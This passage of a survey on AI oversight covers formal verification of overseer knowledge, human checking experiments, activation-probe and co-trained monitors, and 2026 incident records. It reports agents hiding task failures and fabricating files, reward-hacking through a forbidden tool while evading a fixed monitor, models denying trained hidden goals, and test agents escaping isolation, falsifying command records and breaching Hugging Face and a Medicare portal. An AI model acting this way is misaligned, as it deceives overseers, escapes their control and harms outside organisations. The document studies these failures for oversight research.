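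The requirement can be harder to check for correcting the agent than for stopping it. If the engineer must know which repair will work, the program may have to keep track of every set of states she might consider possible. With twenty states, there are at most 400 pairs but about a million sets.

### Complexity and undecidability results

General results cover whole logics, so they include formulas much harder to check than the overseer-knowledge requirement. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and PSPACE-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it.

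| Logic | What agents remember | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, time and references to agents' strategies | only the current observation | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, plus statements about "some global state", with simple temporal operators | only the current observation | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with unrestricted temporal operators | only the current observation | EXPSPACE-complete |
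| Strategic ability with imperfect information | everything they have observed | undecidable |

The first three results are Huang and van der Meyden's. They assume a finite environment, strategies that depend only on the current state, and a program that can quickly tell whether a given strategy is allowed. The combined requirement fits in the first row, as does the version that gives the overseer the system's policy. The simplest algorithm would pair every state with every strategy, which soon becomes impractical. For example, an agent that distinguishes 30 situations and chooses between two reports in each has about a billion possible reporting rules.

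*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves the last result, which earlier papers had credited to unpublished work by Yannakakis. The proof turns any Turing machine, an idealised computer, into a game in which a formula about ability is true exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could check every such formula could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which no program can do.

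This result doesn't make the combined requirement undecidable, even for an engineer with perfect recall, because the search for pairs settles the knowledge half and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off concerns only the next step. The result becomes relevant if a company demands more, for example that several overseers with different information have a joint plan for containing the agent over many nights.

The company could also arrange its overseers so that the problem is decidable again. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove decidability for cases including hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one down sees. The manager who sees only the order and the engineer who sees only the restart don't fit this pattern, but they would if the manager also saw the restart.

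### Undecidability for programs in general

A broader argument is that nobody can verify AI systems because nobody can verify arbitrary programs. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

The overseer-knowledge requirement is undecidable for arbitrary programs too. Take any program P, and build an overnight agent that runs P a little further each night and always reports "clean". If P ever halts, the agent tosses a coin every night from then on and leaves its scope on heads. If P never halts, w is always false, so there is no critical pair and the requirement holds. If P does halt, a night with heads and a night with tails look the same to the engineer, and the requirement fails. A checker that gave the right answer for every agent would therefore tell us whether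 any program halts. ∎

The argument is correct, but it applies to a checker that must handle every possible agent. A company needs only one agent that it can check, and it can refuse to deploy the others. Its checker may return "don't know" as often as necessary, as long as it never wrongly approves an agent. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples of ordinary software that has been formally verified, the operating-system kernel seL4 and a compiler.

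But people wrote that software and could organise the code around the proof. Training doesn't usually produce such orderly systems, so the reply works only if designers can make a learned system, or the parts that matter, checkable in some other way.

### Verification of neural-network agents

A standard network always finishes computing a single output, so the halting argument doesn't apply to one decision. It becomes relevant when a network has a memory and acts repeatedly. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) studies such agents in environments that they see only partly and that may respond in more than one way. Formulas about a fixed number of steps are decidable, but a result for ten steps doesn't cover the eleventh. Formulas about the whole future are undecidable, though the method can still settle some of them, for instance by finding a run that returns to an earlier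 state and so can repeat forever.

These formulas concern time and not knowledge. But if the overseer remembers every report, two copies of the agent are enough to express the requirement without K:

G(same → (w₁ ↔ w₂)).

Here "same" means that the two copies have produced identical reports so far, and w₁ and w₂ are the values of w in the first and second copy. A tool for purely temporal formulas could therefore search for a critical pair up to a fixed number of steps. It would have to handle two networks instead of one, which might more than double the running time.

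Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues verify groups of partly neural agents, in which a neural network interprets what the agent perceives and a conventional program chooses the action. They turn questions about strategic ability over a limited number of steps into systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent whether each network unit of a common type outputs 0 or its input. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to any number of agents built from one template by reducing the problem to a case with a limited number of agents. This could help a company that runs many copies of the same agent.

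These methods would be much harder to apply to a large language model, with its billions of parameters. The analyst would need faster solvers, as well as a behaviour model of the company's servers, software and staff, and a definition of w that applies to all of them.

### Partial routes

Several methods avoid modelling the whole learned system. Each supplies some of what a proof needs and assumes or omits the rest.

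| Route | Behaviour model | Observation model | Definition of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a restricted interface | supplies one for the interface only | supplies it | assumes it |
| Run-time check | does without | assumes accurate records | assumes it |
| Statistical guarantee | uses a sample of runs instead | uses recorded verdicts instead | assumes someone can label the runs |
| FormalJudge | does without | assumes accurate records | supplies a formula |
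| Translation into a strategic logic | assumes it | assumes it | supplies a formula |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | requires a model of the world | does without | requires a specification |

### Proofs about a restricted interface

Suppose the overnight agent can affect the company's computers only through a gateway, a short conventional program that records each command in a tamper-proof log and then carries it out. Let w mean that the gateway carried out a command on a forbidden list. The engineer receives the log. The analyst can assume the agent might send any command at any time, so she doesn't need a model of how it decides. Whatever it sends, the log determines w, so two points with the same log have the same w, and there is no critical pair. If "off" means that none of the agent's commands takes effect, a switch on the gateway is also enough to stop it.

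*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) takes a similar approach to systems of several agents. It derives what each agent can know from the wiring diagram, which determines what each agent observes. A designer can see from the diagram that an engineer who receives only an agent's own reports depends entirely on that agent's honesty.

Since the gateway is a written program, an analyst can also use existing methods to verify what people learn from it. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) describes how to check statements about knowledge in programs with variables such as integers. Some earlier work checked them by translating each one into an ordinary logical formula for a solver. The 2022 method handles knowledge about other people's knowledge, such as whether an auditor knows that the engineer knows w.

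This is the most promising route for a learned system, but it works only for definitions of w that depend on what passes through the gateway. A permitted command to empty a temporary folder may destroy the only copy of the payroll data, and checking the command against the list of forbidden commands won't reveal the harm. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach the servers only through the gateway, which someone has to confirm by examining the network. The engineer may not read the log, so the proof covers the knowledge version of the requirement but not the belief version.

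### Run-time checks and statistical guarantees

A run-time check monitors one run as it happens. It can block a forbidden command, or compare the engineer's verdict with a record that settles w and warn her when they differ. It can't check the knowledge version, because it has no access to the other runs. But it can test part of a behaviour model. If the model implies that the agent never opens a network connection during an update, and the agent opens one, the check can stop it and alert the analyst that her proof no longer applies.

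A statistical guarantee comes from a sample of runs. If an engineer's verdicts are right on all of 3,000 independent nights, the company can be 95% confident that her error rate on such nights is at most 1 in 1,000. The bound applies only to nights like those sampled, and the agent may meet different conditions later or behave differently when it recognises a test. To check her verdicts, someone must establish the truth about w on all 3,000 nights.

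The company could search the same sample for critical pairs by grouping nights on which the engineer saw the same thing. This works for one-word reports but fails for long logs, since two 2,000-line logs will rarely be identical. By the definition of K, a single different timestamp makes two nights distinguishable, even if the engineer can learn nothing about w from it. So a sample without critical pairs is weak evidence that she can tell breaches from quiet nights, and the company would learn more from her error rate.

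### FormalJudge

FormalJudge addresses how to define w. People usually write requirements in ordinary language, which a solver can't use. Zhou and colleagues have a language model break a request into simple factual questions and answer them from the record of what an agent did. Where the record has a fixed format, a conventional program extracts the values instead. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and a solver called Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy them.

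In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if he flies, the hotel booking must start on the day he arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The solver confirms that the $750 total is within the budget and finds that the hotel booking starts a day early.

The example also contains a translation error. The formula requires the hotel to start on or after the day of arrival, so a booking starting on 18 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. The solver can prove that the facts satisfy the formula, but it can't prove that the formula matches what the user asked for.

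Zhou and colleagues tested the method on records from seven AI models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the method's range of accuracy across the seven models and compares it with the same judge deciding directly or writing its own checks in Python.

| Benchmark | What the judge looks for | Direct judgement | With Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | unsafe use of tools | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
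| VitaBench | broken user constraints | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
| Deceivers | fabricated results | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

FormalJudge was the most accurate method for every model on every benchmark. In another test on fabricated results, a judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate when judging agents with 72 billion. This is encouraging for companies that need to supervise a system with a less capable one.

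But the answers treated as correct came from a majority vote of three language models, each of which assessed every record three times, with no human labels. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in the main test, was one of the three, so it helped set the answers. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the scores count those mistakes as correct. The comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because every method used the same judge and the same answers.

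It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from formal proof. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny can prove that something holds for all inputs, whereas Python tests only particular cases. But FormalJudge checks one record at a time, with the facts already filled in, so a correct Python script given the same formula and facts would reach the same verdict. The improvement may come largely from asking the language model narrow questions. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes splits up the request wrongly or misreads the record.

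For the overnight agent, FormalJudge could turn "don't touch anything the payroll team relies on" into a formula and check last night's record against it. This couldn't show that the engineer would notice every breach on other nights, and it could miss a breach if the record had a gap.

### Translating whole requirements

Language models can also write formulas about strategic ability. For *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had two experts write 1,100 examples, each pairing a requirement with its formula. Their best fine-tuned model preserved the requirement's meaning 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the best commercial model they prompted with examples. If errors are independent, a model with 84% accuracy has about a 17% chance of translating ten requirements all correctly.

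Some sentences can be correctly translated into logic in more than one way. "Every agent can prevent a breach" may mean that all agents can prevent the same breach, or that each can prevent some breach, possibly a different one. "An overseer notices every breach" is ambiguous in the same way, so a company that wanted one person to notice every breach might get a formula that lets different people notice different breaches. The logic in this study also has no operator for knowledge, so it can express the ability to stop a system but not the requirement that overseers always know whether it should be stopped or corrected.

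Language models may be more reliable when another program checks their guesses. In Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, a language model proposes strategies and a model checker accepts only those that work. The system was 92% accurate on a set of 4,211 problems, and the experiments went up to 50 states. A language model could similarly propose critical pairs. The checker would reject wrong proposals, but failing to find a pair wouldn't prove that none exists.

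### Guaranteed-safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in a 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe AI", which Zhou and colleagues cite as a motivation for their work. The proposal requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check.

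Such a proof does not depend on the overseer. If w means that the system will have unacceptable effects unless someone stops it, then a successful proof shows that w is false on every run in the model, so the knowledge requirement holds vacuously.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world. An accurate model may be feasible for a battery or a gateway, but an agent that writes to employees can affect the company through whatever they decide to do next. If the model leaves out the employee who follows a bad suggestion, the proof will still succeed. The company would therefore still need an overseer for the cases the model omits, and the proof would not help her recognise them.

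## Experiments: how accurately people and monitors judge AI systems

Experiments compare an overseer's verdicts with correct answers the researchers already know. Unlike a proof, which covers every run in a model, they don't need a complete model of the learned system or its human supervisor, which nobody has. They mostly test the belief version of the overseer-knowledge requirement, because they record what an overseer concluded, not everything her observations implied.

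### People who check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that failed the automatic checks in two, and faulty code that passed them in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. If w means that the code needs correcting, w was true in four of the six tasks.

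When the checks passed, participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager couldn't have used their confidence ratings to find the bad code.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but it often couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. They also had access to the faulty code throughout. If we count the code as part of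 their local state, they "knew" in the sense of K that it was faulty in all 71 cases, even though in most of them they believed it was fine.

The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Success also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

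A better display may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan and take over at any time, but they and the agent still got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the agent had added only two.

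For the third study, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These are rough estimates from a small sample. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the first study, some participants changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was working, so the truth about w also changed.

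People may contribute most when they check something that other monitors can't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counts who caught which errors in three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. She might have caught more if other agents hadn't been checking too. The counts presumably leave out errors that nobody noticed, since each error is paired with whoever caught it. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person often found results that made no scientific sense.

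### Workload and fading attention

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. Typing speed, cursor movement, and heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch didn't distinguish good checking from bad, so a company can't use typing speed or cursor movement to tell whether its overseers are paying attention.

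Participants' attention may also fade quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, though, an engineer whose agent has behaved well for months is especially unlikely to notice its first breach.

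Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. Overseers who have to approve one request after another stop reading them ("approval fatigue"). Agents also produce more plans, tool calls and explanations than overseers can follow, so they lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator has when they need to take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, but don't test these measures.

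### Agents' reports of their own failures

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the overseer is a user who sees only an agent's final report. The researchers gave 11 language models 200 tasks that the agents couldn't complete as instructed. They counted how often each agent failed to mention the problem, using GPT-5 as the judge.

| What went wrong | Average share of reports that hid it | Range across models |
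|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file didn't exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last two rows, agents also invented the missing file and saved it in 22% and 45% of cases. GPT-5 never hid that a file didn't exist, but it hid a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time, so good behaviour in one situation was poor evidence of how it would behave in another.

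These figures measure how often agents hide a failure, not how often their reports are false in ordinary work, because every task tested had something wrong with it. If an agent fails at 5 tasks in 100 and hides 62.5% of its failures, it reports about 98 successes, of which about 3 are false. A user who believes every report of success is right about 97% of the time but misses most of the failures.

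Guo and colleagues also changed the instructions for three of the models. Telling them not to guess and to report any problem reduced the share of hidden failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the requirement for a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, reduced it from 88–95% to 48–73%. A company that needs a fixed format could still include "I couldn't do this" as a permitted answer.

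Newer models still give misleading reports of their work at least occasionally. In one case in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches while clearing out a mailbox and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify playlist, abandoned the removals it had also been asked to make, and reported only the additions. A check for false statements could miss the second case, because noticing the omission requires comparing the report with the original request.

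### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from task performance. After answering, the model writes a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there lowers its reward for the main answer. In one example, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted this in its confession.

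OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it broke them in half the cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. A company would also need to know how often the model gave false alarms by confessing to things it hadn't done.

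The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. Almost all the missing confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

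The LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* includes the objection that this may not last. A model that can predict which false statements will go unnoticed could claim in its confession that nothing was wrong, or admit only something minor. Checking such a confession would be as hard as checking the original answer. The experiment with a weak judge is evidence against this worry for one model, but OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

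### When most alarms are false

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of breaches that set off its alarm, and its specificity is the share of quiet nights on which it stays silent. Suppose a monitor for the overnight agent scores 95% on both, and the agent leaves its scope on 1% of nights. Over 10,000 nights:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No breach | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
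| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. An engineer who trusts every alarm will be wrong about five times out of six, even though the monitor catches 95% of breaches. If half of all nights had breaches, 95% of the alarms would be right. Many laboratory studies are closer to this second case. For example, two-thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a defect.

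The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of a breach from 1% to 16%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.05%. But the engineer should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. In the earlier payoff example, she should stop the agent only when the probability of harm is above 1/6 (16.7%). If every breach led to harm and nothing else did, the probability of harm after an alarm would be 16%, so she should leave the agent running unless she could find out more.

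A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm about 90 of the 95 real breaches and about 25 of the 495 false alarms. About 78% of the confirmed alarms would then be right, though the two checks together would miss nearly 10% of breaches. The company could also lower the false-alarm rate, but with the same sensitivity, it would have to bring the rate below 1% to make half the alarms right. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat intervening on bad outputs while trusting good ones as a more demanding goal than detecting errors.

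### Monitors that read internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, which they had labelled by whether the model stated something it believed to be false.

They then ran two tests of the probes, one with 700 runs and one with 3,140, on agents doing an ordinary task. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to carry out a hidden task that the user hadn't requested. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". An AI judge decided which steps served the hidden task.

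The usual measure of such a monitor is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad step a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. The best probes scored 98.7% and 98.0% on the two tests, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was wider when false alarms were fixed at 1% of innocent steps. At that rate, the best probe for the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor based on another model, Kimi K3. Probes are also much cheaper to run.

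However, a rate of 1% per step can mean many false alarms. If errors are independent, a run of 100 innocent steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same runs on which they measured detection, so the rate might be higher on other runs. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

Another of their experiments is closer to the identical-histories problem. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but the researchers trained one of them to have it. With the models' reasoning removed, the two transcripts have the same structure, so someone who reads only the conversation can't tell which denial is a lie. A probe on the models' activations detected 94% of the lies, with false alarms on 3% of the honest denials. If only 1% of denials were lies, about 24% of its alarms would be right. This is good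 evidence that overseers can use activations to separate a critical pair when they can't do so from the text.

But the same method failed in a slightly different case. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. At a false alarm rate of 2%, a probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it identified the user as being on the free tier, which is no better than sounding alarms at random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as a different character with free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. An overseer who tested the model as a free user would probably conclude that it had no hidden goal, even though it was still giving business customers biased advice.

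This kind of probe detects statements that the model believes are false, so it isn't designed to catch honest mistakes or statements that are true but misleading. The overnight agent's report that it "did not enter the legal server" could go undetected. At detecting whether a model had a hidden goal, the probes did about as well as the simpler method of measuring how likely the model was to admit a lie. The median AUROC across eight models was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the simpler method.

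### Evaluators who see only part of a run

Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on people's approval could make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of result when evaluators see only part of what happened. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the theory with agents that use tools.

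In one test, three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions by searching the web, and they also had access to a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. They used the tool on fewer than 1% of questions before training and on 99.7% to 100% after training that rewarded only the final answer. On 5% to 15% of questions, they presented the tool's answer as an ordinary search result. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have thought the models had become excellent at research.

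Adding a fixed monitor that penalised suspected deception didn't reliably solve the problem. Two of the three models still used the forbidden tool almost every time, and the third used it on 37% of questions. In a separate role-playing test, deception first fell under the fixed monitor and then rose sharply, because the agent found explanations that the monitor accepted. A monitor's detection rate before training may therefore be a poor guide to its detection rate afterwards.

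Li and colleagues' own method trains the monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the whole record and has to quote evidence for each accusation, and a separate verifier decides whether the evidence supports it. Forbidden-tool use fell to about 0% for all three models. In the role-playing test, 6% to 9% of responses were still deceptive. They also tried removing parts of the verifier:

| Verifier | Deception caught | Bad accusations accepted | Forbidden-tool use after training |
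|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 91.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Doesn't check that quotes appear in the record | 97.5% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| Doesn't reason before deciding | 12.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The version with the highest detection rate was useless as a deterrent, probably because it accepted so many bad accusations that behaving honestly did little to protect the agent from penalties.

### Testing a requirement that says "always"

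The belief version of the requirement failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study because many of the participants who left a defect in place believed that the code was correct. To refute the knowledge version, researchers need a critical pair, which they can build deliberately. Because the two models made the same denial, no overseer who reads only such conversations can always know whether a model has a hidden goal.

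No number of successes can show that the requirement always holds. Even if participants had fixed all 71 silent defects, the true miss rate could still have been about 4%. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a result applies to the whole configuration tested: the model, the software around it, the environment it acts in, and whoever gives it authority. A company that updates the model or gives it a new tool has a new configuration to test.

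Average error rates can also hide cases that a monitor always gets wrong. Li and colleagues prove that an agent has no reason to deceive if penalties are large enough and the verifier's expected error stays below a fixed limit on every possible input. They estimate this error from average rates, such as the 8.8% of valid accusations that their full version rejects. The estimate is fair if those rejections are spread evenly, but if they all concern one type of deception that the verifier never penalises, the agent can learn to use that type.

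When breaches are rare, the labels that judgments are checked against need to be extremely accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, which is impressively low. But if a company's records had the same error rate and breaches occurred on 1% of nights, the records would contain almost three wrong labels for every four real breaches.

A company can measure how often its overseers detect breaches by planting harmless ones in the agent's ordinary work and counting how many they notice. It can estimate the false-alarm rate by investigating a random sample of quiet nights. But if a recent failure makes people more careful, as the 12 defects fixed out of 24 suggest, frequent tests will keep the engineer more alert than she would be without them. The measured detection rate will then be too high for a company that stops testing.

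## Incident records: how long overseers were wrong in 2026

In an experiment, researchers know from the start when w is true, but after a real incident, investigators have to reconstruct three dates: when stopping or correcting the system became warranted, when the developer learned this, and when it acted. The time between the first two dates is a detection delay, like those the spacecraft engineers put limits on.

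| Incident | Intervention warranted from | Developer learned | Developer acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 26 May to 11 July, depending on the definition | 20 July, though some staff saw warning signs in late May | 20 July |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | by June | not established | not established |
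| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April | by 30 July | by 30 July |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates, in UTC:

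| Date | What agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | reached the internet without permission | around this time, a team saw this happening and saw an agent using an unauthorised message board |
| 26–27 June | took administrator control of an internal software store | staff investigated an alert, linked it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
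| 4–7 July | overloaded the store until it failed | staff found the administrator-level breach, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | regained internet access, then broke into Hugging Face | had not yet detected the activity |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | attacked OpenAI's own systems | staff investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and began stopping the tests |

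Under the scope definition, w was true by 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. But the May breach happened in training runs, so it may be fairer to count from 26 June, when agents being tested on ExploitGym took control of the software store. That makes the delay 24 days, or nine if only the intrusion into Hugging Face counts.

The date OpenAI learned of the problem also depends on who counts as "OpenAI." A team saw the message board in late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage, so the people deciding whether testing could resume did not have this information.

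The responders made a different mistake on 27 June. They knew about the message board and which test was responsible, but they didn't think this was a reason to stop it. Better reports would have helped only if the responders' view of what warranted stopping had also changed. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

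Shutting everything down also took longer than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of models responsible was off. They later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

### Whether the agents' own records misled anyone

The agents tried to falsify records of their work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. Agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both claims could be true if those logs are separate from the records the agents altered. METR did not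 see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

This falsification probably wasn't the main reason for the delay. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated grader, and the agents' written reasoning stated explicitly what they were doing. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read such reasoning, but mainly when its staff used models for coding, and much less in research tests. By the full-disclosure test, the agents bear little responsibility for what overseers didn't know but could have learned by reading the existing records.

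That conclusion rests largely on OpenAI's own account. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour and excluded how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so it can't confirm who at the company knew what.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), the model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, following a review of billions of old runs prompted by the Hugging Face attack.

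OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency responsible, Services Australia. On 10 September, it emailed an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

OpenAI could reconstruct the breach from its own records, so missing logs don't explain the first delay. Apparently nobody had searched those records for this kind of conduct. It is unclear whether the model disclosed how it had obtained the data when it answered the research question. The government also failed to notice the intrusion, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

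OpenAI already knew about the breach during the second delay, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Waiting for certainty was a poor policy here, because the portal stayed online for another 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and an early warning would have done very little harm even if some details had been wrong. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

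The eventual warning also seems to have contained a mistake. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. But OpenAI's later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but the government apparently still held a false belief for more than two weeks because it relied on the developer's report.

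### Anthropic's breaches and the German wiki

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the first breach. Anthropic may have learned of the breach well before announcing it, so this is an upper limit on how long the company was unaware. The misconfiguration explains how models in a test could reach real organisations, but not why the earliest breach took so long to come to light.

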